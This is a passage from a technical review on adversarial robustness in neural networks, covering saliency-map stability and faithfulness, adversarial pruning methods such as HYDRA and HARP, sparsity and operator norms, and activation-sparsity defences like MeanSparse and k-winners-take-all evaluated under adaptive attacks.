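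### Do explanations stay the same when the answer does?

If two nearly identical images get the same prediction, the reader of a saliency map would expect nearly identical explanations. A small gradient doesn't ensure this. The map changes when the gradient changes, so its stability depends on curvature. For a one-layer network H(w·x), the map is H′(w·x)·w, and Bhusal and colleagues show that moving from x to x′ changes it by at most

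max|H″| · ‖w‖₂² · ‖x′ − x‖₂

Chalasani and colleagues found an even closer link in one-layer networks, where adversarial training has the same objective as ordinary training with a penalty on Integrated Gradients attributions. The penalty is the largest sum of the attributions' absolute values for any input change within the ℓ∞ budget. The attributions always add up to the change in the loss. Under the worst perturbation they are all positive, so the penalty equals the increase in the loss that the attacker causes. This equivalence doesn't automatically extend to deep networks, whose gradients can vary in more complicated ways.

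Experiments on deep networks have had mixed results. Bhusal and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images, kept only the images whose predictions did not change, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from adversarially trained networks changed less than those from ordinary networks on all three datasets. When Gong and colleagues swapped 10% of the training data and started from different random weights, maps from their robust networks also stayed more alike.

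But adversarial training did worse on another measure, relative output stability (ROS). It finds the nearby image with the same prediction that gives the highest value of

‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

where φ is the saliency map, z contains the class scores, and the division by φ(x) is done entry by entry. The formula also prevents the denominator from becoming too small. A lower value is better, because it means that the explanation changes less for a given change in the class scores. These are the results for plain gradient maps:

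| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes maps sparser at the expense of relative output stability (ROS). Part of the apparent loss of stability may come from the ROS formula, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores. Suppose a map entry of 1 changes by 0.1 in both an ordinary and a robust network, while the class scores change by 2 in the ordinary network and by 0.5 in the robust one. The ratio is 0.05 for the ordinary network and 0.2 for the robust one, although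 the maps are equally stable. Robust training is meant to make the class scores change less, and that alone can raise ROS.

The other division, of each entry's change by its original value, causes a similar problem. An entry that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 adds a relative change of 1 to the numerator, ten times as much as an entry that goes from 1 to 1.1. Sparse maps contain many entries close to zero, and nobody would notice such small changes in them on a screen. The results still show that a robust network can give different explanations for almost identical outputs, but they don't show that its maps look less stable.

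To keep rapid fluctuations out of the gradient, the smoothing step blurs the network's feature maps after the first block of layers and adds the result back to the original maps. Smoothing improved ROS noticeably on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter gave the best ROS for plain gradients but the worst for Integrated Gradients (11.94, compared with 9.19 for adversarial training without smoothing).

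### Are cleaner maps more faithful?

A gradient map is faithful if it highlights what the network uses. Shah and colleagues found that the maps of ordinary networks can be very unfaithful. With ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative when they kept fewer than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest. For networks trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, DiffROAR was positive and rose with the perturbation budget.

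DiffROAR is an indirect test, because it measures what a new network can learn from the selected pixels rather than what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which pixels determined the label. Each image has a block containing a handwritten 0 or 1, which sets the label, and a block containing a meaningless pattern. The digit is equally likely to be above or below the pattern. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block almost never changed a prediction.

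Even so, the ordinary networks' maps highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit in the top block, the ordinary networks' maps became correct too. They call the problem feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. They proved that ordinary training of a very wide network with one hidden layer can produce gradients of equal size in every block where the evidence could appear, regardless of where it is in the current image.

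Such a map shows the gradient correctly. The network is sensitive to small changes in the meaningless block because a digit could have been there. But sensitivity to a region doesn't mean the network used it as evidence for this prediction. Robust training makes sensitivity match the evidence more closely by reducing it where the current image contains no evidence.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation for why this happens. Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Some small changes move along this surface, for instance by altering the shape of an ear, while others, such as random noise, move off it. A squared penalty on the gradient splits into two parts:

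‖∇f‖² = ‖∇f along the surface‖² + ‖∇f off the surface‖²

The network needs some sensitivity along the surface to distinguish the classes, so reducing it increases the classification loss. Reducing sensitivity to changes that move off the surface barely increases the loss, because the training images all lie on the surface. Moderate robust training therefore mostly removes sensitivity to changes that look like noise. The remaining sensitivity looks meaningful because it points towards other plausible images.

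To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, noise-based smoothing and ℓ2 adversarial training. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They also compared each network's gradients with directions from a diffusion model that lead towards more realistic images. As robust training became stronger, sensitivity off the surface fell first, and the gradients resembled the diffusion model's directions more closely. Beyond a certain strength, sensitivity along the surface fell too, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients resembled those directions less.

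This fits the results of Gong and colleagues, whose most informative maps came from light penalties. It also shows that sparsity and meaningfulness are different properties of a map. ℓ2 training made gradients more meaningful in these experiments and raised DiffROAR in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but Lunk and colleagues found that it doesn't make gradients sparser.

The gain in faithfulness is not equally clear in every test. Bhusal and colleagues removed the most important pixels according to each map, filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels, and measured how much the network's output suffered. A higher score means that the map found pixels that mattered more:

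| Dataset | Plain gradient: ordinary | Plain gradient: adversarial | Integrated Gradients: ordinary | Integrated Gradients: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

For plain gradients, adversarial training made a small difference on CIFAR-10 and almost none elsewhere, even though people found the maps much clearer. The ImageNette network was also only weakly robust (12.2% robust accuracy), so its results may be limited evidence of what stronger robust training would do.

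A faithful gradient map can also show that a robust network relies on features it shouldn't, such as the background. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier's gradients can highlight the object alone only if the background carries no information about the label. In many datasets it does carry some, and Moayeri and colleagues found that ℓ2 robust training can make a network rely on it more. A faithful map of such a network should highlight the background so that an auditor can see this reliance.

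### Features inside the network

Saliency maps describe a network's input, but many researchers want to understand the features it computes along the way, such as the presence of fur or a wheel. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a pattern of activity across several neurons and the patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It makes single neurons hard to interpret, because the same neuron responds to several unrelated things.

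Superposition could also make a network easier to attack. Suppose a later layer detects fur by measuring how closely the activity matches the fur pattern, and the patterns for 100 other features each overlap with it by 0.05. Few of those features are active on an ordinary image, so the overlap barely affects the fur reading. But an attacker can raise the reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, without adding any fur, by changing each of the 100 features by 0.1 in the direction that increases it. The attack adds up many small effects, as an attack on a linear score does with many small weights.

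Robust training doesn't necessarily reduce superposition. A network could become more robust by representing fewer features, which would leave more neurons for each one and might make the neurons easier to interpret. But it could also keep every overlap between features and make each feature harder to activate with small pixel changes. The attacker in the example could then change each of the 100 features by only 0.01, and the fur reading by only 0.05, but the neurons would be as mixed as before. Both networks could have the same clean saliency map, so a better map is not evidence that the neurons are easier to understand.

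## Can a network with few weights be robust?

In experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks with 90% of their weights missing were about as robust as complete ones. On ImageNet, robustness starts to fall when fewer weights are missing. A network that relies on only a few of its neurons can also be much easier to attack. Before these experiments, there were reasons to expect sparsity to hurt robustness and reasons to expect it to help. Mądry and colleagues had found that very small networks could fail to learn anything useful from PGD training, which suggested that robustness needs spare capacity. But every missing weight also removes a path by which a perturbation can reach the output, so sparsity might have helped.

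### Pruning before, during and after training

To prune a network, an engineer chooses a mask, a list with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove. Adversarial pruning looks for the mask with at most k ones that gives the lowest loss under attack. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so nobody can try every mask. The simplest shortcut is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero.

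*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys more than 50 papers and identifies 26 methods for producing pruned, robust networks. Fifteen of them prune after training. They usually train a dense network adversarially, remove weights, and fine-tune the rest with more adversarial training. It makes little difference whether they remove the weights in one step or in several rounds. Six methods choose the mask, which determines the weights to keep, before the main training. One of these six never trains the weights, but searches for a robust subnetwork in a network with random weights. The other five methods change the mask during training, so that the mask and the weights adapt to each other.

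Early experiments gave mixed results on whether pruning improves robustness. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) describes one study in which heavy magnitude pruning preserved clean accuracy but substantially reduced robustness. In another, structured pruning with ordinary training gave results competitive with adversarial training. The studies used different pruning and training methods, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The second result also calls for caution, because many networks that seemed robust without adversarial training later failed against stronger attacks.

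### Sparse training and robust overfitting

*Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses sparsity to reduce robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy when adversarial training runs too long. Its method, Flying Bird, starts from a random sparse mask. Every 2,000 training steps, it removes the smallest weights and restores the same number of missing connections, choosing those where the loss has the largest gradient and starting their weights at zero. A variant, Flying Bird+, also adjusts the number of weights, removing more when the gap between training and validation accuracy widens and restoring more when the validation loss stops improving.

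They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. "Best" is the version that did best on validation images, and "final" is the network at the end of training:

| Network | Weights removed | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 51.10% | 43.61% |
| Flying Bird+ | 80% | 51.70% | 47.51% |
| Flying Bird+ | 90% | 50.88% | 49.27% |
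| Magnitude pruning | 90% | 49.31% | 46.11% |
| Random pruning | 90% | 47.09% | 44.97% |
| Small dense network | Same size as the 90% networks | 46.81% | 45.48% |

At the end of training, the 90% sparse Flying Bird+ network has almost six points higher robust accuracy than the dense one. With early stopping, which requires no extra training, the dense network is 0.2 points ahead. Sparsity therefore reduces overfitting but adds little to the best robustness achievable with early stopping. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images shrank from 38.8 to 15.2 points, mostly because the sparse network fitted the training images less well.

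The saving in computation is more impressive. Training the 90% sparse network took less than a tenth as many arithmetic operations as dense training. The saving in time is probably smaller, because scattered zeros cause irregular memory access.

The small dense network has about as many weights as the 90% sparse networks but is four points less robust than Flying Bird+ at its best. Random pruning does barely better than the small network. The number of weights matters less than which connections they form, which may explain why Mądry and colleagues' small networks did badly while heavily pruned large networks do not.

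### HYDRA: learning the mask from the robust loss

Magnitude pruning assumes that small weights matter little. HYDRA, which Sehwag and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead learns which weights matter under attack. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a dense network adversarially, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a score that starts in proportion to its size.
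3. For each batch, keep only the k weights with the highest scores and generate adversarial examples against the resulting sparse network.
4. Compute the loss on those examples and adjust the scores to lower it.
5. After the search, fix the mask and fine-tune the remaining weights with adversarial training.

Step 4 has a difficulty. A small change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. HYDRA gets round this by pretending, during the backward pass only, that the mask rises and falls with the scores. If gᵢ is the derivative of the robust loss with respect to weight i after masking, the update is

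sᵢ ← sᵢ − η · wᵢ · gᵢ

where wᵢ is the frozen weight and η is the step size. Removed weights get a gradient too, so they can return.

Suppose a network can keep only one of two weights, 0.5 and 0.4, and their initial scores equal their sizes. HYDRA starts by keeping the larger one. If g is 0.2 for the larger weight and −1 for the smaller, a step with η = 0.5 lowers the first score to 0.45 and raises the second to 0.6. HYDRA then keeps the smaller weight instead, whereas magnitude pruning would always keep the larger.

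HARP, a later method, uses similar scores and also learns how many weights to remove from each layer. S2AP can be added to either method. Before each update, it shifts the scores slightly in the direction that most increases the robust loss and computes the gradient there. The search then favours masks whose robust loss stays low when the scores change slightly. S2AP also perturbs the weights in the same way during fine-tuning.

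### How much robustness survives

In a 2024 survey, Piras and colleagues retested existing methods under the same conditions with stronger attacks. Barsbey and colleagues, citing this benchmark and another study, say that specialised methods have only a marginal advantage over simpler weight-based pruning.

The S2AP experiments show how robustness changes with sparsity. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

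| Weights removed | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP | HARP | HARP with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.73% / 47.55% | 81.47% / 48.30% | 81.26% / 48.86% | 81.36% / 50.10% |
| 90% | 80.85% / 46.76% | 80.89% / 47.27% | 81.62% / 49.47% | 82.10% / 50.34% |
| 95% | 80.83% / 42.95% | 80.14% / 44.21% | 82.88% / 48.29% | 82.68% / 49.50% |
| 99% | 80.51% / 36.10% | 80.93% / 37.24% | 80.72% / 42.24% | 81.46% / 42.98% |

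Clean accuracy does not show how much robustness a network loses to pruning. With HYDRA, clean accuracy stays within half a point between 80% and 99% sparsity, while robust accuracy falls by more than 11 points. An engineer who checked only clean accuracy would conclude that the weights removed in that range were redundant.

HARP loses less, and at 99% sparsity it is six points more robust than HYDRA. This suggests that the number of weights left in each layer matters a great deal when few remain. At 95% sparsity, HARP's robust accuracy is above the 44.28% that Gonçalves and colleagues measured for a dense ResNet-18. This comparison is rough because they used plain adversarial training, while the pruned networks were trained with TRADES.

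S2AP raises robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points here. Results for the same method vary by up to about 1.4 points between runs, so some of these gains may be noise. Piras and colleagues also chose the perturbation strength by the robust accuracy it produced, which may favour their method. On a WideResNet-28-4 pruned to 99% with HYDRA, S2AP lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 42.28% to 42.01%.

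Fine-tuning lets the remaining weights adapt, which helps to explain why carefully chosen pruning masks improve robustness so little. In a VGG-16 network pruned to 99% sparsity with HARP, S2AP raised robust accuracy from 24.22% to 36.41% before fine-tuning, but only from 41.38% to 42.04% afterward.

Networks tolerate less pruning on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. With HARP and S2AP, a ResNet-50 had 34.60% robust accuracy at 80% sparsity, 25.61% at 90% and 15.75% at 99%. Clean accuracy at the same sparsities fell from 62.42% to 55.00% and then 34.18%. The stated perturbation budget is 8/255, twice the usual ImageNet budget, so these figures aren't comparable with leaderboard results. The drop between 80% and 90% still shows that a level of sparsity that is safe on CIFAR-10 may be too high for a harder task.

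### Why relying on a few neurons is riskier

HYDRA and Flying Bird remove individual weights, which leaves zeros scattered through the network. Hardware benefits more from removing whole neurons or filters. To allow this, engineers often train a network so that a few neurons in each layer hold most of the weight magnitude and the rest are dispensable. Barsbey and colleagues argue that this concentration is itself a weakness, even before any neurons are removed.

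Their argument rests on operator norms, which measure how much a layer can magnify a change in its input. The ℓ∞ operator norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the weight matrix, where each row holds one neuron's incoming weights. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's ℓ2 length. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, measures the overall size of the weights without regard to their arrangement. Three 4 × 4 matrices with a Frobenius norm of 2 show how much the arrangement matters:

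| Matrix | ℓ∞ operator norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (four 1s on the diagonal) | 1 | 1 |
| A single nonzero entry, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A single nonzero row, (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 |

If an attacker changes every input by 0.1, each output of the identity matrix changes by 0.1, while the only active output of the second matrix changes by 0.2. Concentrating the same total weight in one neuron doubles the attacker's effect on that neuron's output.

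Deleting three of the four 1s in the identity would not, on its own, change either norm from 1. The risk to robustness comes from the surviving weight growing to 2, which may happen when training makes a few neurons replace many.

Sparsity across neurons raises the ℓ∞ norm, while sparsity within each neuron's weights lowers it. In the third matrix, all the nonzero weights belong to one neuron that uses all four inputs, so an ℓ∞ attacker can change its weighted sum by 0.4. Making that row sparse, as in the second matrix, halves this change. The spectral norm is 2 in both cases, so sparsity within the row doesn't help against an ℓ2 attack.

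Barsbey and colleagues' theorem gives an upper bound on these norms. In the simplest case, k directions have equal strength and the rest have none. For a layer with h neurons and h inputs, the bound is then

‖W‖₂ ≤ (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm and ‖W‖_F the Frobenius norm. For the identity, k is 4 and the bound is exactly 1. For the matrix with a single entry, k is 1 and the bound is 4, twice the true norm. A higher upper bound doesn't prove that a layer is more sensitive, only that it could be. Barsbey and colleagues therefore also prove a lower bound, which in this simple case is ‖W‖_F/√k. It gives 1 for the identity and 2 for the single entry, so for one layer with a fixed Frobenius norm, strong concentration does force the spectral norm up.

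For a whole network, the theory again gives only an upper bound. A perturbation that one layer magnifies can fade if the next layer magnifies different directions. In small networks for MNIST, the bound on the loss caused by attacks was about ten times the measured loss, but the two rose and fell together (correlation 0.947).

### Testing the effect

To produce this concentration, Barsbey and colleagues added a group penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. They fine-tuned two pretrained transformers with different penalty strengths and attacked them with AutoPGD, a version of PGD used in AutoAttack. The networks had no adversarial training, so the attacks used a quarter of the usual ℓ∞ budget, 2/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy:

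| Penalty strength | ViT on CIFAR-10 | Swin on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% / 38.3% | 88.9% / 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% / 36.9% | 88.7% / 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% / 21.9% | 88.0% / 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% / 12.3% | 88.1% / 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% / 11.1% | 87.5% / 8.3% |

The Swin results are more informative because clean accuracy falls by less than two points while robust accuracy falls by 30 points. A weak penalty does little harm to either network. It even made some convolutional networks slightly more robust, although stronger penalties then made them less robust.

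Other experiments support the proposed mechanism. In a network whose first layer had a few dominant directions, PGD perturbations quickly aligned with the strongest one. Concentration also made the network more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, single perturbations that fool it on many images. Increasing the overall size of the weights made ordinary attacks more effective, but not universal ones. As the three matrices suggest, an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on individual weights could offset the harm from neuron-level concentration under ℓ∞ attacks, but it did not help against ℓ2 attacks on networks with a few dominant singular directions.

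Adversarial training raised robustness overall but did not remove the effect of the group penalty. ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at the full budget, with adversarial examples making up half of each batch, were still less robust when the penalty was stronger.

Barsbey and colleagues then removed filters from two adversarially trained networks, one with the penalty and one without. The penalised network did not match the other network's unpruned clean or robust accuracy at any level of pruning. But the unpenalised network deteriorated much faster as they removed more filters. The penalty is therefore useful for someone who must remove many filters, although it makes the network somewhat less robust even before pruning. Fine-tuning after pruning restored clean accuracy better than robust accuracy, even when it used adversarial examples.

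Careful pruning can reduce the damage. Barsbey and colleagues got better results by letting the number of removed filters vary between layers and by discouraging large differences among the strongest filters. They also examined HARP and a method that rearranges and prunes groups of filters. Both kept operator norms lower than simpler pruning did, although neither was designed to do so. The second method uses no adversarial training. These results fit the theory but do not show that lower norms are why the methods work.

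### Moderate and excessive sparsity

The amount of sparsity may matter as much as the kind. According to a summary by Barsbey and colleagues, Feng and colleagues found in 2025 that moderate sparsity can make a network more robust, while excessive sparsity makes it fragile again. Feng and colleagues attribute the fragility to ill-conditioning, which means that a layer stretches some directions far more than others. The condition number measures this as the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest. The identity has a condition number of 1, and a layer that doubles one direction and shrinks another to a tenth has a condition number of 20.

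This account fits the pruning results reasonably well. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-4 pruned with HARP had about 50% robust accuracy at 80%, 90% and 95% sparsity, but 44.68% at 99%. However, its clean accuracy also fell by six points at 99%, so lost capacity alone could explain the drop in robustness, without any change in conditioning. The sparsity at which robustness starts to fall also varies with the method, network and task, so no single level is safe for all of them. HYDRA's ResNet-18 was already losing robustness at 95%, and the ImageNet networks at 90%.

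### Can pruning ever hurt a robustness guarantee?

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with these results. They study reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy chooses actions to earn rewards. An attacker perturbs what the policy observes by up to ε. Their theorem limits the reward that the attacker can take away to

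C · B · ε

where C depends on the task and the type of policy, and B is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. To compute B, they bound each layer's spectral norm by the smaller of two quantities and multiply the results. One quantity is the Frobenius norm. The other is the square root of the largest absolute row sum times the largest absolute column sum. Setting a weight to zero can't increase either, so pruning can't increase B.

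The theorem covers only the removal of individual weights while all the others stay fixed, in policies that draw actions from a Gaussian distribution with fixed covariance or from a softmax over a list of options. Its guarantee applies to the bound B, and the network's actual sensitivity can rise when B falls. For example, a layer with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a bound of 2, while its spectral norm, which measures its actual sensitivity, is √2, or about 1.41. Replacing −1 with zero lowers the bound to 1.73 but raises the spectral norm to 1.62. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that a sharper bound, based on the network's local gradient, need not fall with pruning.

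The theorem is therefore compatible with Barsbey and colleagues' findings. In their experiments, training concentrates the weights and can enlarge the ones that remain, whereas the theorem applies only when no weight grows. Pedley and colleagues also prune during training in their experiments, so their guarantee applies to each pruning step but not to the whole process.

They tested pruning on three simulated robots and compared the rewards with those of an unpruned policy that had also trained against perturbed observations. Magnitude pruning at the best level of sparsity gave 1.23 to 1.26 times the unpruned policy's reward, averaged over the attacks. But they chose that level from the same results, which inflates the gain. The best levels also varied widely. The paper's text gives a range of 30% to 70%, but half of the 12 combinations of robot and pruning method did best at 85% or 90%.

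The gains were not reliable across training runs either. Pedley and colleagues trained each policy from five random starting points and reported the worst of the five. The worst run was below the baseline in seven of the 12 combinations, and for magnitude pruning on the two-legged walking robot it was 0.53 times the baseline. Pruning may raise average robustness in such tasks, but the title's claim is much stronger than the evidence.

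### When hardware removes weights at random

A fault in a chip can also set a weight to zero. Unlike pruning, it chooses weights at random and allows no retraining afterwards. Dangarikar and Merkel simulated such faults in a small convolutional network for MNIST. They pruned the smallest weights, retrained the network with adversarial examples, and then set some of the surviving weights to zero. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.3, with the standard deviation over five runs:

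| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% of remaining weights faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.17% ± 0.92 | 60.47% ± 29.54 |
| 20% | 92.25% ± 1.52 | 71.07% ± 10.55 |
| 40% | 91.26% ± 1.27 | 81.07% ± 4.67 |
| 60% | 92.32% ± 1.27 | 78.95% ± 7.37 |
| 80% | 89.59% ± 1.28 | 54.82% ± 17.83 |

Without faults, pruning had little effect on accuracy. Pruning 40% of the weights and then retraining did not reduce accuracy, whereas losing 40% at random lowered the unpruned network's accuracy by about 30 points. Networks with 40% or 60% of their weights pruned seemed to tolerate faults best, but the runs varied so much that this ranking is uncertain. When 80% of the remaining weights were faulty, every network's accuracy was close to chance.

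Adversarial training made the networks more sensitive to faults. Their clean accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates than that of ordinarily trained networks, and the difference was clear once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from the training images and that accumulating faults push it back, but they did not test this explanation. MNIST is far easier than CIFAR-10, so the tolerance for pruning in this experiment may not carry over to harder tasks.

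### Does this sparsity help people understand the network?

Adversarial pruning still leaves far too many weights for a person to read. A ResNet-18 with 90% of its weights removed has about 1.1 million left. Chen and colleagues show saliency maps in which their sparse networks focus more closely on the main object than the dense network does, but the maps are selected examples.

OpenAI's language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* are much sparser, and were sparse from the start. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and studied 20 simple tasks, such as closing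 a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

The circuit for that task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of the opening mark to the place where the string should close. Freezing everything outside such circuits at its average value left performance on the task intact, while freezing the circuit itself severely damaged performance.

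The sparse models are easier to interpret, but the researchers describe them as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. For a model of fixed size, more sparsity made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models eased this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. Each circuit still took about a day of a researcher's work.

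A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. A weight can still do different things in different circuits, so an explanation based on one task may not hold for others.

Understanding a circuit can also show how to attack it. One of OpenAI's sparse models decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by estimating how deeply the list is nested. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, but among 100 tokens they average only 0.02, the same as a single bracket among 50. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat and close it with one bracket.

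The researchers tried longer lists, and the model did fail to close them correctly. This attack changes the length of the text and has no ε, so it doesn't measure robust accuracy in the usual sense. The attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. Sparsity made the weakness easier to find but didn't protect the model from it.

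## Do sparse activations and sparse features help robustness?

Two methods that make a network's activations sparse seemed to improve robustness, but the improvement disappeared under attacks adapted to each method. Unlike weight pruning, these methods keep all the weights and simplify the values that pass through the network. Restricting each feature to a few pixels has stronger theoretical support, at least against ℓ∞ attacks, but the experiments are small.

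### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, published in 2024, modifies a network after adversarial training has finished:

1. Take an adversarially trained network and freeze its weights.
2. Over the training images, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel's values just before the activation function.
3. Whenever the network runs, replace every value within ασ of its channel's mean with μ, and leave all other values alone.
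4. Apply the activation function and continue to the next layer.

The deviation from the mean becomes sparse, but the activation does not necessarily. If a channel has μ = 2 and σ = 1, and α is 0.2, every value between 1.8 and 2.2 becomes 2, so an attacker who moves a value from 2.05 to 2.15 has no effect. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image but give an attacker many places to make small changes.

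The parameter α sets how much the network discards. If a channel's values follow a normal distribution, α = 0.2 flattens about 16% of them, α = 0.5 flattens 38% and α = 1 flattens 68%. The weights stay fixed, so an engineer can try several values without retraining and stop before clean accuracy drops noticeably. The largest CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy fell only from 93.68% to 93.60%.

Under AutoAttack, the same model's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, the highest in Bunzel's comparison. But the flattening step also interferes with the attack. Inside the flattened band the output is constant, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show how to push a value out of the band. At the edge of the band the output jumps. Moving a value from 2.19 to 2.21 changes the output from 2 to 2.21, about ten times as much as the input changed. An attacker could exploit these jumps, but the gradient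 doesn't show where they are.

A standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network forward, including the flattening step, but pretends on the way back that the step was a smooth function that behaves similarly. For steps that clean up their input, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that it often works to pretend the step did nothing at all. RobustBench now lists results for MeanSparse under both of AutoAttack's versions of PGD combined with BPDA. In the table, the last column is the lowest robust accuracy that any listed attack achieved:

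| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 59.64% | 58.92% |

In every row, the modified network is slightly less robust than the original. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, and the final ImageNet figure comes from the model list that Croce and colleagues maintain. That list shows the same pattern for a ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet (58.22% with MeanSparse, 58.48% without) and for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 (84.33% with, 84.97% without).

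Most of these losses are well under a point, too small to establish that MeanSparse does harm. The unmodified networks have also been tested against fewer attacks designed for them, although they contain no flattening step for BPDA to work around. The results do rule out the reported gain. RobustBench ranks each model by its lowest known robust accuracy, which puts the unmodified WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues first, at 73.71%. The 75.28% record is best read as a measurement that was about two points too high.

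RobustBench accepts only defences that generally have nonzero gradients, give the same output every time and don't run an optimisation loop. MeanSparse meets all three conditions and did not trigger RobustBench's warning for unreliable AutoAttack results. The overestimate was still 3.1 points for one CIFAR-10 model, more than the margin between many neighbouring leaderboard entries.

### k-winners-take-all

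An earlier method had the same problem far more severely. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a whole layer and sets the rest to zero, where k is a fixed share γ of the layer's size, usually 10% or 20%.

If a layer keeps only its largest values, the output can jump when two values swap rank. Suppose the layer keeps the larger of 1.00 and 0.99, and the next layer multiplies the first by 5 and the second by −5. The result is 5. If an attacker raises the second value by 0.02, the layer keeps that one instead, and the result becomes −5.05. With ReLU, both values would pass through, and the result would move only from 0.05 to −0.05.

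Xiao and colleagues wanted these jumps, and proposed a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". It has so many discontinuities around each image that a gradient is no use for predicting the loss a short distance away. They proved that the wider the layer, the smaller the input change needed to change the set of winners. They argued that training still works because the jumps are dense when the input changes but rare when the weights change. Training converged slowly at low values of γ, so they started with a larger value and reduced it in small steps.

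They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four white-box attacks and one black-box attack, and reported the worst result for each network. With γ = 10%:

| Training | ReLU: clean | ReLU: robust | k-winners: clean | k-winners: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.6% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 49.8% | 76.6% | 55.0% |

They also considered BPDA but dismissed it, because they knew of no smooth function close enough to k-winners-take-all and expected the errors of any approximation to build up from layer to layer.

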